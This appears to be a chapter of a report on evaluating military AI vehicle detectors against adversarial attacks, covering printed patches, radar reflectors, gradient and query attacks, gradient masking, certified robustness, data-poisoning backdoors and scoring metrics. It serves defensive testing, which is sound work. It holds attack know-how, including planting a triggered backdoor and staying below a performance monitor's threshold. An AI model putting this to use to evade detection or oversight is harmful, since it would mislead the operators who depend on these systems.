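Keeping the network's details secret made little difference. An attacker with no inside information reduced its accuracy to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may be so uniform that any substitute model the attacker trains ends up much like the real one. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

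An enemy usually can't edit the pixels in somebody else's camera, so the researchers next tried printed patches. They designed the patches to fool three vehicle detectors, using complete knowledge of each. Patches added digitally to the detectors' own datasets cut detection to nearly zero. The researchers then attached printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it driving from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At 100 feet, the patches still made the detectors report the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer capture the patterns clearly, and the patches stopped working.

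Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from distant surveillance would take a patch the size of a football field, which no truck can carry. But a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which depends on the lens as well as the height. With the drone camera's 20 mm lens and 4-micrometre pixels, a one-metre patch is 167 pixels across from 30 metres, 25 from 200 metres, and less than one from 25,000 feet. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about wide views from high up, but much weaker evidence about a small drone that descends for a closer look.

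They also argue that a moving vehicle couldn't stay hidden for long. Video has 30 frames a second, so a patch that worked in 99% of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that failures in successive frames are independent. But a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be far longer.

One radar attack used a simulated corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that returns a strong echo. Adding a reflector to each vehicle lowered a detector's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. A reflector also makes a bright spot that could draw an analyst's attention.

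In the audio experiment, crude changes beat the optimised attack. Software for recognising Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised noise | 70% |
| Plain static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% did serious damage, and listeners could not hear the difference. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the optimised noise, because the researchers had computed that noise against transcription software. Still, an enemy will use whatever works, so an attack test should include simple changes as well as optimised ones.

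Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. They did not study decoys, which could overwhelm analysts with false alarms. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that those papers contained cherry-picked examples.

### Which should testers do first?

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, argues for starting with ordinary cybersecurity. Its committee judged that conventional threats, such as software flaws, insiders and attacks on networks, "frequently dominate" the new ones. Much of the research on attacking AI assumes free access to the model, which a well-defended system shouldn't allow. Zhang and colleagues add that an enemy who broke into the network to alter images could do more destructive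 things there. On this view, evaluators should first look for the security flaws that let an attacker in, because fixing them stops both kinds of attack.

The committee itself replies that an attack computed on an accessible model may also work on a hidden one, as it did in RAND's first experiment, and that some attacks never go through the network. It recommends "zero trust", a policy of continually checking every user, device and data source, and claims that this covers most or all of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too optimistic, because these checks can confirm that a picture came from the right camera but not that the truck in it is undisguised.

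Enemies also have a reason to invest in these attacks, because every drone with the same parameters has the same weaknesses. An enemy who finds one pattern that works can print it for every truck. The committee expects the attacks to develop as quickly as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s. While RAND's study was under way, other researchers published an audio attack that needed no access to the model's internals and worked through the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests. Field evidence is scarcer. Researchers typically test these attacks under "relatively pristine control", according to the programme description in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025).

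Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly defenders would notice an attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern may work only once if defenders discover it, because they can retrain the model to recognise it. They estimate that developing a fix takes days or weeks and sending out new software takes hours. But the time needed to notice the attack depends partly on luck, because a truck hidden by the pattern triggers no alert. Keeping spare models didn't help much. When the researchers divided the training data among three models so that two could stay in reserve, each model got only 10% to 12% of attacked images right, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

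Which tests should come first depends on the system. If software in a guarded data centre sorts pictures taken from 25,000 feet, conventional cyber testing should come first. A drone that flies low over enemy trucks needs early tests with printed patterns. Attacks on stored images take so little effort that evaluators should nearly always run them, so the main decision is which other tests get the limited flights and exercises.

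### Joining the two tests

Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with a realistic threat assessment. Evaluators ask whether the enemy would want to interfere with the system, what the enemy could plausibly change, what that would cost, and what the defenders could do about it. For the drone, the answers might limit the attack to sheets that fit on a truck roof and that two soldiers can attach in ten minutes.

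The image tests can then supply tactics for the field exercise. Testers compute a few thousand patterns within those limits, try them on stored images, print the best 20 and fly over them at the planned heights. They give any that still work to the opposing force, which uses them as it likes, and nobody warns the platoon. On some nights the trucks should carry plain sheets of the same size, so that evaluators can tell whether the pattern hid the truck or any cloth over the roof would have. The exercise should also inform the image tests. If the soldiers find that stripes of mud work just as well, testers can photograph the stripes and add them to the image tests.

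Some attacks are too expensive or dangerous to stage. For hidden triggers planted in a model during training, the National Academies committee suggests simulating an attack that makes the model fail and checking whether the monitoring software detects the failure. Evaluators could test a crew similarly. If the printed sheet hid the truck on 90% of passes, they could have software delete 90% of the detector's correct marks during an exercise and see how long the operator keeps trusting the detector. The committee found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood, so even a few such exercises would be informative.

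A joint test can also reveal failures that a count of missed trucks would leave out. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Citing the official investigation, Zhang and colleagues report that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but if the drone's tracking software worked the same way, a pattern that made a truck's label switch back and forth between "truck" and "building" could stop the drone from following it, even though the detector had marked something in every frame.

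## How are attack test cases built and their results read?

To build an attack test, evaluators decide what the attacker may do and then search for the most damaging change within those limits. A model can pass because it is robust, because the limits were tight, or because the search was poor.

### Deciding what the attacker may do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong answers, or learn secrets about the model or its training data. Capabilities include querying the model and changing the model, its training data or the inputs it receives in use. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box in between.

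A threat model for evasion also has to state the permitted change. Here are two for the drone:

| | Enemy with a captured drone | Enemy who has only seen drones overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Stop the detector marking a truck | Stop the detector marking a truck |
| Knowledge | The detector's parameters | Only what is public about similar detectors |
| Access | Unlimited queries to the captured copy | None |
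| Permitted change | A one-metre printed sheet on the roof | A one-metre printed sheet on the roof |

Evaluators usually run the white-box attack even if they think capture is unlikely, because it comes closest to the worst case. They also need to choose the attack's goal carefully. For example, making the detector report the truck as a building is harder than making it miss the truck in any way, so if the first attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the second would fail too.

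Most published research leaves out the sheet and limits how much the attacker may change the pixel values. Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three values by 3, 4 and 0 steps, the ℓ∞ size is 4 and the ℓ2 size is 5. A common limit is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, which allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, a difference people can barely see.

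### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be an image, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the attacker's change. The loss, L, is the score that training tries to lower, and it is high when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker chooses δ to:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

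A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a model's output. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 2, so the model reports a vehicle. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 (about 8/255) lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, and the model no longer reports a vehicle. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only 0.03, so adding random noise to test images is no substitute for an attack.

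Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Evaluators should determine the strongest attack separately for each image. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 unaltered images right. One attack fools it on 30 of those and another on 25, with 13 in common, so at least one attack fools it on 42 images and its robust accuracy is 48%. An evaluator who ran only the more successful attack would have reported 60%. For a detector, the equivalent figure is recall under attack.

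### Gradients, queries and transfer

In the toy model, the attacker can tell from the weights which way to move each pixel. A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, but an attacker who knows its parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats.

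An attacker without the parameters may still be able to query the model. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can start from an image the model already gets wrong and look for a smaller change that still works. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An enemy who captures the drone may be unable to read the detector's parameters but could show it a thousand pictures in an afternoon.

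An attacker with no access to the target model can compute the attack on a stand-in model, and it may also work on the target, as it did in RAND's experiments. Researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and often work on networks of different designs.

Evaluators should record which of these attacks they ran. If a contractor delivers the detector as a sealed program, government testers can run only query-based and transferred attacks. A good result then applies only to enemies who also lack the detector's parameters.

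### Digital and physical changes

An attack on stored images sets each pixel exactly, but a printed pattern has to work from many heights and angles despite the effects of the printer, the weather and the camera. Testers can allow for this by searching for the pattern with the highest average loss over many random rotations, distances and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Vassilev and colleagues cite physical attacks of this kind, including stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. They consider object detectors harder to fool than classifiers because the attack has to succeed in several candidate boxes of different sizes.

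A sheet covers a small part of the picture, which the attacker can change as much as they like, whereas the 8/255 limit allows a faint change everywhere. A model can withstand one kind of change and fail against the other. Results also depend on which pixel limit is used. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models between their usual robust accuracy and the worst case over several ways of measuring the change.

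Real attackers may use simple methods instead of optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to evade the detector, using methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Why a weak attack makes a defence look good

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack could lower it. Developers who test their own defence have little incentive to look hard for an attack that would break it.

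Some defences make the search fail without making the model harder to fool. Suppose developers round every pixel to one of 32 brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Accuracy under attack might stay at 85%. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then apply the resulting changes to the real system, where accuracy might fall to 5%. Researchers call this loss of a usable gradient "gradient masking" and an attack designed around a particular defence an "adaptive attack".

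Vassilev and colleagues cite three studies that broke published defences in large numbers:

- Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images.
- Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences that relied on gradient masking, by using an approximate gradient.
- Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Several of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

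This record is a good reason to distrust a defence that only its developers have attacked. Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best in practice. Developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

One sign that a white-box attack was too weak is that a black-box attack succeeds on images where it failed, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Evaluators can also plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change and against the attacker's effort, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* did for 15 attacks and 16 defences. With no limit on the change, an attacker could turn every image plain grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it levels off above that, at 40% for example, the attack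 isn't working. If accuracy is still falling when the attacker runs out of steps, the attack needs more steps. Software can automate some of these checks. *Auto-ART* reports that an automatic check found gradient masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it, although with so few setups the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four methods, some white-box and some black-box, and needs no tuning for each model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper introducing the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications by fooling models on images where the original attacks had failed. The leaderboard restricts which models can enter because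 some designs defeat standard attacks without being robust. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The highest AutoAttack scores in that July 2026 paper were:

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 classes) | ℓ∞ size of 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
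| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 size of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 classes) | ℓ∞ size of 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ size of 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these scores may understate what developers could now achieve. Still, on ImageNet, the top model misclassified 38% of images after changes too faint for most people to notice, including the 21% it misclassified without any changes.

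Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models classified 8.5 percentage points fewer of these images correctly, on average, than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14 points, counting only exact matches of design. Papers about defences rarely report this comparison, so a buyer who reads that a robust model has 84% accuracy can't tell whether robustness lowered it by two points or ten.

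Small differences in procedure also change the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four methods on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

These figures are of little use for predicting the recall of the drone's truck detector under attack. The National Academies committee found that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences built against known attacks don't work against novel ones. The leaderboard is more useful for checking claims. If a contractor reports 95% robust accuracy on ImageNet under the 4/255 limit, the most likely explanation is that the test used a weak attack.

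### Why attacked images go out of date

Like the printed sheet, an attacked image is made to exploit one set of parameters and may not fool a retrained detector. Suppose evaluators attack version 1 of a detector and store 1,000 of the resulting images. Version 1 has a recall of 20% on these images. The developers then retrain the detector, and version 2 has a recall of 70% on the same images, but its recall is 22% when the evaluators attack it directly.

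Evaluators should therefore keep the unaltered images, the threat model, and the attack software with its settings so that they can generate new attacks for each version. They also need enough computing time and access to every version, which the contract has to specify.

Stored attacks are still useful. The 70% is a fair estimate of how version 2 would perform in the narrower case where an enemy has captured version 1 but not yet version 2. Old attacks also make a quick first check, because if a detector fails on them, testers know it is weak without having to build a new attack.

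### What a certificate covers

An attack that fails leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. One way to get certificates for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed and Cohen and colleagues improved. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the majority. The certified ℓ2 radius is:

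R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer (it must be above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, so no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the answer.

The certified radius covers only small changes to the image. From 200 metres, the one-metre sheet on the truck fills 25 × 25 pixels in the drone's camera, or 1,875 colour values. If the sheet changes each of them by 0.5, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.5 × √1,875 = 21.7, about 34 times the certified radius.

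The certificate applies to the noisy majority vote, not to the original classifier. It guarantees that the vote's answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. Because the software estimates p from a sample, there is a small, chosen probability that the certificate itself is wrong. Each image needs its own certificate, so a drone that made 1,000 noisy copies of each of 30 frames a second would have to run its classifier 30,000 times a second.

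Certified and attacked results are most useful together, because certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose the smoothed classifier is correct on 450 of 1,000 test images with a certificate for the chosen limit, and the best attack within the same limit leaves 620 correct. Its robust accuracy on those images is then between 45% and 62%. A stronger attack or a better proof could narrow that range.

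Other methods verify the network itself. One early tool, Reluplex, uses a logic solver to check small networks. Later tools handle larger ones, but Vassilev and colleagues say they are still limited by the amount of computing they need and the types of calculation they support. For printed sheets, a more relevant certificate covers any change within a connected region of limited size. The National Academies committee quotes work by Salman and colleagues, who reduced the usual loss of accuracy and speed by using vision transformers, a newer type of network. A certificate for regions of 32 × 32 pixels would cover the one-metre sheet from 200 metres but not from 100 metres, where it is 50 pixels wide.

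### Hidden backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a weakness instead of having to find one. Suppose somebody adds 200 pictures of trucks to the developers' 20,000 images. Each truck has a yellow triangle on its roof, and each added picture is labelled "no vehicle". The detector learns to treat the triangle as a sign that there is no vehicle, so it misses trucks that the enemy has painted with the triangle but otherwise works normally. This is called a backdoor, and the triangle is its trigger.

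An independent test set with no yellow triangles can't reveal this, however large it is. The developers' own test set may be even worse. If they split their images at random, about 40 of the 200 poisoned images end up in the test set with their false labels, and missing those trucks counts as a correct result.

Testers can't try every possible trigger either. A black-and-white pattern of 4 × 4 pixels has 65,536 versions and fits in about 300,000 positions in a 640-by-480 image, giving about 20 billion cases for each test image. Triggers can also be ordinary objects. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers used sunglasses and earrings to trigger a backdoor in face recognition.

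If testers have the model's parameters, they can search for a small pattern that reliably makes the model give the same wrong answer. Another method is to train a second model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which can require training thousands of example networks first. Most of these methods assume a fixed trigger pattern. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Finding a trigger is therefore useful, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is clean.

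The National Academies committee calls testing against all triggers intractable. It recommends making the attack difficult, mainly by protecting the data, and fitting systems with a monitor for drops in performance. Testers would check the monitor with a simulated backdoor. For the drone, they could train a copy of the detector with their own trigger, fly it over trucks that carry the trigger, and record how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. They would also need flights without the trigger to count false alarms.

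This tests the monitor but doesn't show whether the real detector has a backdoor. The committee also proposes monitors only for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. Suppose the drones normally mark about 300 vehicles a day, and that number varies by about 17 by chance. If the enemy uses the trigger to hide three important trucks, the drop is too small for the monitor to detect reliably. Protecting the training data is the main defence against that kind of attack.

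### GARD, Armory and SABER

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has paid for some of the tools evaluators use for these tests. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack rather than one attack at a time. GARD produced Armory, an open-source test bed. An evaluator writes a file that names the dataset, model, defence and attack, and Armory runs the combination in a self-contained software environment so that other teams can repeat the test. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started.

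GARD researchers also published APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The photographs include real lighting, angles and camera faults, which digital attacks lack. But the researchers designed the patches to fool three detectors, so another detector may do well on the photographs and still be easy to fool with a new patch.

A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concerns complete systems. Its manager, Bastian (2025), states in a presentation of the same name to potential contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. The programme aims to build a model AI red team that combines physical changes, attacks on the learned component, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of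 AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that testers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. An attack counts for SABER only if it makes the AI fail, so jamming that only cuts a radio link is outside the programme.

The plan from March 2025 covers 24 months, with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, and the red team's effectiveness is:

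R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. DARPA's target, set before the exercises, is for R to be 40% higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first.

Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. With T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.14. If the red team then finds a way to do the same damage faster and more cheaply, with T = 0.2 and C = 0.1, R rises to 3.33. This is a 56% improvement, well above the target, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Cheaper attacks matter because an enemy will use them more often, but someone deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see P on its own.

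The slides for the drone exercise list the mission success rate as the measure without an attack, but the failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, these definitions would make P rise and the red team's score fall as the attacks got better. The formula works if testers use the success rate in both cases.

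## How are the results scored?

To turn a detector's outputs into a decision, evaluators choose how to score a single case, which slices to report, how to combine the slices, and what result counts as a pass. Any of these choices can change which of two detectors looks better, so evaluators should make them before seeing the results.

### Matching boxes

So far a vehicle has been either found or missed, but a detector draws a box that rarely fits exactly. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. If a truck's correct box is 120 by 50 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 90 × 50 = 4,500 pixels. Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,500 = 7,500 pixels, so the IoU is 4,500 / 7,500 = 0.6.

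At a cut-off of 0.5, which is common, the truck counts as found. At 0.75, the same box counts as two errors, a missed truck and a false positive. A loose box is good enough to show an operator where to look, but not for other software to calculate the truck's position. Each truck can match only one box, so a second box on the same truck is also a false positive.

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the operator sees only boxes above some threshold. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds. Evaluators rank the boxes by confidence and calculate the precision each time they reach a correct one. Here is a test with five trucks and six boxes:

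| Rank | Correct? | Precision so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 100% |
| 3 | no | |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 75% |
| 5 | no | |
| 6 | yes | 4/6 = 67% |

Average precision is the sum of those four precisions divided by the number of trucks, or (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.68. The detector never found the fifth truck, so that truck adds nothing to the sum. Researchers often average again over vehicle types and IoU cut-offs, and call the result mean average precision.

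Average precision is a good way to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is less useful for deciding whether to field one, because a drone runs its detector at a single threshold, and two detectors with the same average precision can have quite different recall at that threshold.

When a model outputs a number, such as the distance to a vehicle, evaluators have to decide how much worse a large error is than a small one. If one model's errors are 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres and another's are always 4 metres, the first has the lower mean error (3 against 4) but the higher mean squared error (21 against 16). The choice matters more for learned models than for traditional statistical ones because, according to the AI guidebook, extreme errors are not unusual in learned models.

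### Unequal costs

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The AI guidebook notes that for most real missions, decision makers would prefer one of these models over the other.

Weighting each kind of error by its severity is more informative. The detector in the first example missed 20 of 100 vehicles and raised 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it might miss 10 and raise 60. The lower threshold prevents 10 misses but adds 50 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The users only need to agree on whether the ratio is above or below five, not on its exact value.

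If the detector's confidence is a reliable probability p, the costs also determine the best threshold. It should mark a vehicle when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For a convoy search in which a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the marks help someone choose targets and a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

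Precision also depends on how rare vehicles are. In the first example, a tenth of the tiles contained a vehicle and precision was 89%. If only one tile in 1,000 contained a vehicle in the field, there would be 100 vehicles in 100,000 tiles. The same detector would find 80 of them, but at the same false-alarm rate (10 in 900) it would also mark about 1,110 empty tiles, so its precision would be 7%.

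### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the marks it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, evaluators group marks by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its marks that are correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of marks in each group, is the expected calibration error.

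A low figure can hide a serious problem. All the marks in this table have a confidence of 80%:

| Weather | Share of marks | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 80% | 85% |
| Snow | 20% | 60% |
| Together | 100% | 80% |

The calibration error is zero overall, but it is 5 points in clear weather and 20 in snow, where the operator most needs a warning. Evaluators should therefore calculate calibration for each slice. They also need to report it alongside accuracy, because a model that gave every image the same confidence, equal to the overall frequency of vehicles, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish images with vehicles from those without.

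### Credit for abstaining

Some detectors can abstain, for example by showing a warning that the view is too unfamiliar to judge. Suppose a detector gets 895 of 1,000 images right when it has to answer every time. If it can abstain and does so on 100 images, half of which it would have got wrong, it gets 845 of the remaining 900 right. Its accuracy rises from 89.5% to 93.9%.

The detector has avoided 50 errors by abstaining 100 times, which is an improvement if an abstention does less than half as much harm as an error. An abstention might do very little harm if an operator is free to look at the picture, but a lot if that operator is already watching four drones.

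Measuring accuracy only on the images a detector answers would reward it for answering only the easiest ones. Evaluators should also report the share of images it answered, preferably as a curve that shows how errors fall as it abstains more often. The credit for abstaining depends partly on the operating domain. Thick fog is outside the drone's domain, so abstaining there is the right response and can earn full credit. The developers promised that the detector would work in snow, so always abstaining there avoids false marks but breaks that promise.

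### Slices and weights

Suppose evaluators test the drone in clear weather, haze and snow, using image tiles, half of which contain a vehicle. They also estimate how often the unit will fly in each condition.

| Weather | Accuracy | Expected use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 97% | 60% |
| Haze | 90% | 30% |
| Snow | 55% | 10% |

Weighted by expected use, the score is 0.6 × 97 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 55 = 90.7%. With equal weights, it is (97 + 90 + 55) / 3 = 80.7%. The score on the worst slice is 55%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing on these tiles.

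| Score | Result | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted by expected use | 90.7% | Whether the drone is good enough overall for a unit with this mix of weather |
| Equal weights | 80.7% | Which version copes better across the domain when nobody knows the mix |
| Worst slice | 55% | Whether to allow flights in snow, and where to collect more data |

The 90.7% score applies to one unit's expected weather. The same detector would score 66.2% for a northern unit that expects 10% clear weather, 20% haze and 70% snow.

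The weighted score is also a poor guide for developers. If they retrain the detector and accuracy rises to 75% in snow but falls to 94% in clear weather, the weighted score rises only from 90.7% to 90.9%, while the equal-weight score rises to 86.3%. Developers can make this kind of trade on purpose. According to the AI guidebook, they can change the formula that guides training to improve a model's worst results in exchange for a lower average.

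There are two ways to average recall when a detector sorts vehicles into types. Suppose a test set contains 90 trucks and 10 tanks, and the detector finds 90% of the trucks but only 30% of the tanks. The micro-average, which pools all the vehicles, gives a recall of 84%. The macro-average, which counts each type equally, gives 60%.

Worst-slice scores should be read with some caution because, among many small slices, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. If the detector were exactly 90% accurate in all 81 of the drone's original combinations, and evaluators tested each with 20 images, there would be a 60% chance that at least one combination scored 70% or lower. Evaluators can name a few important slices in advance and use new images to retest any other slice that scores badly before drawing a conclusion.

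### Corruption error and relative robustness

For altered images such as those in ImageNet-C, slices have both a type and a severity, and some types are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared each model's errors with those of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let E(c, s) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is:

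CE(c) = sum over s of E(c, s) for the model / sum over s of E(c, s) for the reference

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all the corruptions. A value below 1 means that the model generally makes fewer errors than the reference on altered images. Here is a small example with two corruptions at three severities:

| Error rate | Unaltered | Snow | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
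| New model | 5% | 10%, 20%, 30% | 15%, 25%, 40% |
| Reference | 20% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 30%, 50% |

For snow, CE is 60/120 = 0.50, and for blur it is 80/100 = 0.80, so the mCE is 0.65.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which measures how much performance each model loses. It subtracts the model's error on unaltered images from each of its error rates before dividing. For snow, the new model's total becomes 5 + 15 + 25 = 45 and the reference's becomes 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, which gives 0.75. For blur, the totals are 65 and 40, which gives 1.63. The average is 1.19, so by this measure the new model is less robust than the reference, even though it makes fewer errors in every column of the table. The reference looks robust because it was already wrong so often on unaltered images that its error had less room to rise.

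A simpler measure of relative robustness has the same weakness:

relative robustness = accuracy in the hard condition / accuracy in the normal condition

The drone's detector scores 55/97, or 0.57, in snow. Guessing by coin flip would score a perfect 1, because it is right half the time in any weather. Relative measures can still help developers tell whether a model has become better at handling snow in particular or just better in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with the newer and much more accurate ResNet models, they found almost no change in relative robustness. But anyone choosing a model for use in snow should compare the models' accuracy in snow.

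### Attack results as a curve

Robust accuracy, the share of cases still right under the strongest attack tried, depends on how much the attacker may change. One figure covers one limit. For the printed sheet, evaluators can repeat the attack at several sizes, computing a new pattern each time:

| Width of the sheet | Recall, detector A | Recall, detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sheet | 90% | 82% |
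| 0.5 metres | 80% | 77% |
| 1 metre | 40% | 65% |
| 2 metres | 10% | 30% |

An evaluator who tested only one sheet size would choose A if it was the half-metre sheet and B if it was the one-metre sheet. If a commander has the whole curve and learns that the enemy has started to use larger sheets, they can look up the new recall without waiting for another test.

These figures should stay separate from the weather scores. Evaluators can weight snow by how often it falls, but the enemy decides how often to use the sheet. Combining the 90.7% weather score with a score of 40% under attack would give 85.6% if attacks had a weight of 10% and 65.4% if they had a weight of 50%, and evaluators would have no good reason to prefer either weight. A combined score would also hide the tradeoff that Bunzel measured, in which robust models were less accurate on unaltered images. The two figures are also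 uncertain in different ways, since a weather score from a limited sample may be too high or too low, but measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit.

### From model score to mission effect

Technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with how well it does in operations, as the think tank CNAS (2025) notes. One reason is that other parts of the system can filter out the detector's errors. For example, tracking software might report a vehicle only if the detector marks it in at least three of five frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the results would be:

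| What the camera sees | Chance of a mark in one frame | Chance that the tracker reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck in clear weather | 80% | 94% |
| Truck in heavy snow | 40% | 32% |
| Shadow that resembles a truck | 5% | 0.1% |

The tracker removes nearly all the false alarms and helps with trucks in clear weather, but it lowers recall in heavy snow. In practice the benefit is smaller because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, as with RAND's patches.

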